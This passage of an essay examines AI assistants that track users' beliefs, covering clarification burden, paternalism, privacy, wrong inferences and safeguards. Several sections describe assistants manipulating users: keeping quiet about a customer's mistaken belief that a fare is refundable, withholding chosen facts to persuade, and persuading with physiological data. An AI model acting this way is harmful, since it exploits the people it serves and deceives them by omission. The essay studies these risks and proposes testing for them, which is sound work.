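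Suppose that when researchers don't question them, participants resolve 60% of the ambiguities with the assistant that never asks and 75% with the one that has a belief summary. If questioning them halfway through raises these figures to 72% and 78%, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 6.

Asking people to mark their next stop on a map would reveal less than giving them a list of bakeries. The researchers should also ask about decisions where nothing is wrong, so that participants don't take a question as a sign of a problem. Questions about whether the assistant understood them are the riskiest, because many participants may never have wondered about that. It would be safer to ask those last.

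Even asking people to rate a belief before the conversation can affect the results, since they may then feel committed to it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which measured beliefs before and after a chat with GPT-4o, included unrelated questions at the start to reduce such effects. It also asked participants afterwards to describe their thinking in their own words.

In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, some participants rated their belief before explaining it in more detail, and others rated it afterwards. Everyone gave a rating before talking to the AI, so this comparison can't show what happens when people aren't asked for one. The statements that people rated also differed in length between the two groups.

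The delivery task allows a more direct check because the researchers write the notes, so they already have a good idea of what participants believe at the start. They could ask half of the participants nothing until the end, then compare the two halves' final answers and deliveries for each assistant. If the earlier questions affect the results, the half questioned only at the end gives the fairer comparison between assistants, and the other half shows when beliefs changed.

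## Could tracking users' beliefs burden, patronise or manipulate them?

Even if a trial showed that belief tracking left people better informed, some might reasonably refuse to use it. The assistant could waste their time with questions, lecture them when they only wanted an answer, or correct mistakes they had never made. Whoever controlled the assistant could also use its record of their beliefs against them.

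### How much questioning is too much?

Every check takes some effort from the user, and most checks may be unnecessary. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 phrases and 18 are misunderstood, which is the overall rate in the Map Task. If it catches 12 of these and also asks about 5% of the other 982, the user faces 61 questions, 49 of them unnecessary. A user who answers about four unnecessary questions for each useful one may stop reading them carefully, so that even the useful questions no longer catch misunderstandings.

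In *Better Slow than Sorry*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) argue for "positive friction", even though they accept that users may find it intrusive. The term covers moves that deliberately delay a conversation to get a better long-term result, such as asking a question, stating an assumption ("I assume you mean the center of town") or adding details that nobody requested.

They prompted two kinds of assistant to make these moves. One booked hotels, restaurants and the like, and the other did household tasks in a text-based simulation. GPT-4o-mini played the user.

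| What the assistant added | Bookings that succeeded | Household tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Stated assumptions | 59.0% | 52.2% |
| Questions | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Extra detail | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% |

For bookings, the combination worked best and did not lengthen conversations on average. For household tasks, questions helped, but the combination did worse than the silent version. İnan and colleagues suspect that the assistant used up its limited steps talking. The silent version had no way to consult the user, so part of the gain from questions may come from having that option.

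İnan and colleagues warn that too much friction could frustrate people and drive them away, but they didn't measure this, and simulated users don't lose patience. They write in a caption that friction increases user satisfaction, but their experiment tested how accurately models could predict satisfaction scores, not whether friction raised them.

The *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* suggests two limits on an assistant's interventions. A separate program could allow an intervention only when it predicts that the task is at risk of failing, or the assistant could intervene at most once in a fixed number of utterances. The second limit is easy to build but crude, because if a user makes two ambiguous requests in a row, the assistant has to guess at one of them.

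Evidence from real people is scarce and mildly reassuring. Crowd workers who wrote documents with Wu and colleagues' more interactive assistant finished sooner and were more satisfied. In a longer study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an assistant about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's assistant had a summary of their answers to a questionnaire, another's had access to their earlier conversations, and a third's had no personal information.

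The study varied what information the assistant had about people, not how often it questioned them, so it offers only indirect evidence about burden. About 10% of participants dropped out, with no significant difference between the groups, and people found the personalised assistants no creepier than the ordinary one. But participants earned a bonus for finishing all five sessions, so the dropout rate is a poor guide to whether they would have stopped using the assistant at home.

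On the first day, people with either personalised assistant were less willing to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant may feel presumptuous if it seems to know someone too soon. But the assistant with a memory had nothing stored yet, and its effect was almost as large as that of the assistant with the questionnaire. Both assistants had instructions to tailor their replies, so a familiar manner may have put people off more than the knowledge itself. The gap narrowed over the week, especially for the assistant with the questionnaire.

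### Who decides which beliefs need correcting?

A correction can be unwelcome even if it takes no time. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to choose a wedding date that suits her horoscope. She may believe in astrology, or she may be humouring her mother. Either way, she wants a date, not a lesson on evidence. On moral questions, such as whether assisted dying should be legal, there is no official source that settles the answer. An assistant that tried to correct people's beliefs on such questions would impose its developer's views on everyone who used it.

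Deferring to preferences avoids this. People usually know their own circumstances better than a company does, and they have to live with the results. Deferring to them also does not entitle developers to decide what people ought to think.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences still shouldn't be decisive. People form preferences from their values and reasons, which can change or rest on mistakes. People in bad circumstances may stop wanting anything better, and an addictive product can create a desire for more of itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels. A patient may want reassurance tonight and also want to be someone who faces facts, and telling an AI to satisfy her preferences doesn't settle which one it should put first.

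Tan and colleagues still see uses for preference data. They think a single reward score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh one consideration against another. They also point out that raters in RLHF usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it suits their own tastes. On this view, the raters' labels are evidence about a standard the assistant should meet. If being helpful includes leaving the user well informed, preference training can teach an assistant to do that, as long as raters can tell whether a reply does.

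### Would informed preferences close the gap?

One compromise is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew more. This gives the right result for the woman in London, because if she had known that 3 April was Good Friday, she would have preferred a reply that told her so. But the assistant can apply the rule only if it notices that she may mean 3 April, so it still has to consider her beliefs.

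The compromise works less well when someone prefers not to know. Suppose a woman has decided not to find out whether she carries the gene for an incurable disease. She wants not to know, so what she would want if she knew the answer is irrelevant.

Tan and colleagues are more concerned about changes in values that don't come from learning. Suppose a man leaves a career in finance for a monastery and gradually stops caring about money. His new preferences may be no better informed than his old ones, so more information won't settle which preferences an assistant should serve when he asks about his pension. On contested questions, the compromise also requires someone to decide what counts as being informed.

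Tan and colleagues propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant instead. This assistant stays uncertain about what people want and respects the values behind their requests. It leaves hard choices to them but helps them make informed ones. It may also refuse to harm others. Tan and colleagues don't offer a complete standard, and they think society should negotiate one.

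This ideal suggests that when correcting users, an assistant should mention a relevant fact once and then help. The woman who asks for a bus to her bank on Good Friday would learn that the bank is closed and still get the directions. The woman planning her wedding would get her date. This rule answers the charge of paternalism in clear cases, but someone still has to decide which questions are settled. A developer that treats vaccine safety as a matter of opinion to avoid complaints still fails its users, even if it respects their autonomy in one sense.

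### Does knowing what people believe make them easier to manipulate?

An assistant that can detect a misunderstanding can also exploit it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they say they designed their method for transparency and repair. The design gives limited protection, because an assistant can use the same inference about someone's beliefs to correct a misunderstanding or to take advantage of it. Suppose a travel company's assistant notices that a customer wrongly believes a cheap fare is refundable. It could tell her or keep quiet, and its training reward determines which it learns to do.

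The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a common definition of manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest arguments that lead people to endorse their new beliefs. Researchers disagree about where the boundary between the two lies, but an assistant that kept quiet about the fare to make a sale would fit the definition of manipulation, even though it said nothing false.

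*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises the broader concern that a model that understood someone's values, biases and emotional weaknesses could choose the arguments most likely to overcome their resistance. Over time, it could shift what they want towards whatever benefits the model's owner. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that experiments on whether personal information makes AI more persuasive have given conflicting results.

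*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against the fear that tracking users' beliefs would make them much easier to manipulate. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about political issues. Some models had personal information, such as the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. Having this information made the models more persuasive by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and by less than 1 point whichever method of personalisation the researchers used.

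For comparison, models simply told to persuade moved opinions by 8.3 points, and those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A model trained to persuade may therefore be the greater danger, whether or not it has a profile of the user. But the models without personal information could still learn people's reasons by talking to them, so the comparison measures only the benefit of having that information in advance.

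A smaller study seems to show the opposite. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a 2025 experiment with 900 people found that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. Because both the persuader and the access to information differed, this result doesn't show how much the information contributed.

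*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested information much closer to what a belief tracker would hold. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader had nine facts about the proposals, four of which the target lacked. Two particular facts would lead the target to the persuader's choice, but all four would lead it to a different one, so success depended on what the persuader left out.

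OpenAI's o3 first tried to persuade a program that reasoned strictly from the facts it had. It succeeded 65% of the time when it could see what the program knew and valued, but only 6% of the time when it had to find this out. With people acting on their own views, it succeeded 94% and 43% of the time, respectively.

The result with people is fragile. It comes from 18 games with the information and 23 without. The researchers had excluded more than half of the experiment's trials because the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers, and the difference was no longer significant when they relaxed this rule. In another version, where people acted on values the researchers had given them, the figures were 66% and 51%, not a significant difference.

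These experiments may disagree partly because they gave models different kinds of information. Knowing someone's age or opinions may add little to a good argument, but a persuader who knows which facts she lacks can choose which ones to withhold. A belief tracker would collect this second kind of information, so the small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found doesn't rule out the danger.

People may also give away information without saying anything. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot that sometimes received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. After the researchers told them, the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33.

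The chatbot with the data was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, which may explain part of the difference. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness may also have lowered people's ratings. But Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that disclosure reduced the data's effect on people's opinions, so people who know about the sensors may feel less persuaded even though their opinions change just as much.

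### How much does an assistant need to remember?

People can lose privacy even if nobody manipulates them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes this loss as reduced control over information that a system collects, infers, keeps or reuses beyond what the user understands or authorises. Inference is a particular problem for belief tracking because an assistant might guess someone's religion, rightly or wrongly, from a few questions about diet and holidays, even if they never mentioned it.

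People may also reveal more than they realise. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the number of personal details that people shared rose faster over the week if their assistant remembered earlier conversations. Yet these people didn't report sharing more than the others. The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis, so the finding needs replicating.

Many misunderstandings can be resolved without a lasting profile. To answer the question about bank hours, the chatbot needs to establish which Friday the woman means, but it doesn't need to keep this information after the conversation ends. A kidney condition, by contrast, could affect medical advice for years. For long-term records, *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) recommends asking for explicit consent and letting people inspect, edit and delete what the system has stored. More privacy does mean less convenience, because an assistant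 that doesn't store information has to ask for it again.

### What if the assistant gets someone's beliefs wrong?

An assistant that misreads a user may correct an error they never made. In Zhu and colleagues' Map Task study, GPT-5 was weakest at inferring what speakers meant, matching the earlier labels 59.8% to 64.1% of the time. A speaker's meaning has to be inferred mostly from the phrase itself, whereas listeners often show how they understood it by what they say next.

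Zhu and colleagues give more weight to GPT-5's better results for listeners because their method relies mainly on what the listener believes. But a chatbot's user is often the speaker, so GPT-5's weaker results for speakers may be more relevant. Zhu and colleagues warn that such errors could cause needless interventions, and they recommend human oversight where the stakes are high.

Models can also be poor at finding out what someone believes. In Moore and colleagues' study, persuaders tried to persuade a program that truthfully answered questions about its knowledge and values but gave no information unless asked. Humans asked an average of 6.1 questions, revealed 2.5 facts and succeeded 29% of the time, while o3 asked 4.7 questions, revealed 5.3 facts and did no better than chance. o3 may have failed at planning rather than at understanding beliefs, and newer models may do better. But o3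 was good at persuading people, so a persuasive assistant doesn't necessarily understand its user.

Tailoring a response to a wrong guess about the user can be worse than not tailoring it at all. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones. Appeals tailored to the right person beat generic ones in only one of two studies. Wrongly correcting a user could do more damage than a badly tailored appeal, because it might talk them out of a true belief.

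How sure the assistant should be depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the user holds the false belief, $g$ the benefit of correcting it and $c$ the harm of correcting someone who doesn't hold it. Correcting her is better than saying nothing when $p\,g > (1-p)\,c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the assistant should speak up whenever it is more than 10% sure. If the two are equal, it should speak up only when it is more than 50% sure.

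Careful wording can reduce the harm. "You seem to have forgotten that Friday is a holiday" would irritate a user who had remembered. "Banks are open on 27 March but closed on Good Friday, 3 April" helps her whichever date she means, without implying that she forgot. This works when there are only a few likely misunderstandings, because an answer covering twenty of them would itself be a burden to read.

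### Which safeguards answer which objection?

No single safeguard deals with every objection, and some make another problem worse.

| Safeguard | Objection it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Show users what the assistant thinks they believe | Wrong attribution, and part of the privacy problem | Users have to read it, and it doesn't show how the assistant uses the information |
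| Let users set how often the assistant questions them | Burden and paternalism | Users can't know how often they are mistaken |
| Ask or challenge only above a risk threshold | Burden and trivial corrections | The assistant may underestimate the risk |
| Delete inferred beliefs when the task ends | Privacy, and manipulation that relies on old information | The assistant may have to repeat questions |
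| Test whether the assistant exploits mistakes | Manipulation | Testers need access to the finished product |

A chatbot may need only a few words to show a user what it has inferred about her beliefs. If the chatbot had begun its reply with "Assuming you mean Friday 27 March", the woman in London could have caught the error herself. This works best when the inference is about what the user means. A user is less likely to spot her own false belief about the world when it is shown to her, because she thinks it is true.

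A setting for how often the assistant asks questions, like the controls that Clark and colleagues propose, works better with a risk threshold. The setting could change how much weight the assistant gives to an interruption in its rule for asking. Someone who chose few questions would then not be asked about minor details but would still get a warning about insulin. Kaur and colleagues' limits on the strength of an intervention could also apply, so that the assistant responds to a weak suspicion with a brief question rather than a lecture.

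Settings like these offer little protection from manipulation if the company that runs the assistant profits from it. Wei and colleagues call for a mode that actually doesn't use the sensors, and a belief tracker could have a similar off switch. Outside testers could also look for exploitation by posing as customers of the travel company, some who wrongly believe that a fare is refundable and others who wrongly believe that it isn't. An honest assistant would correct both mistakes equally often. An assistant that corrects only the mistake that might lose the company a sale is using what it knows about customers against them.
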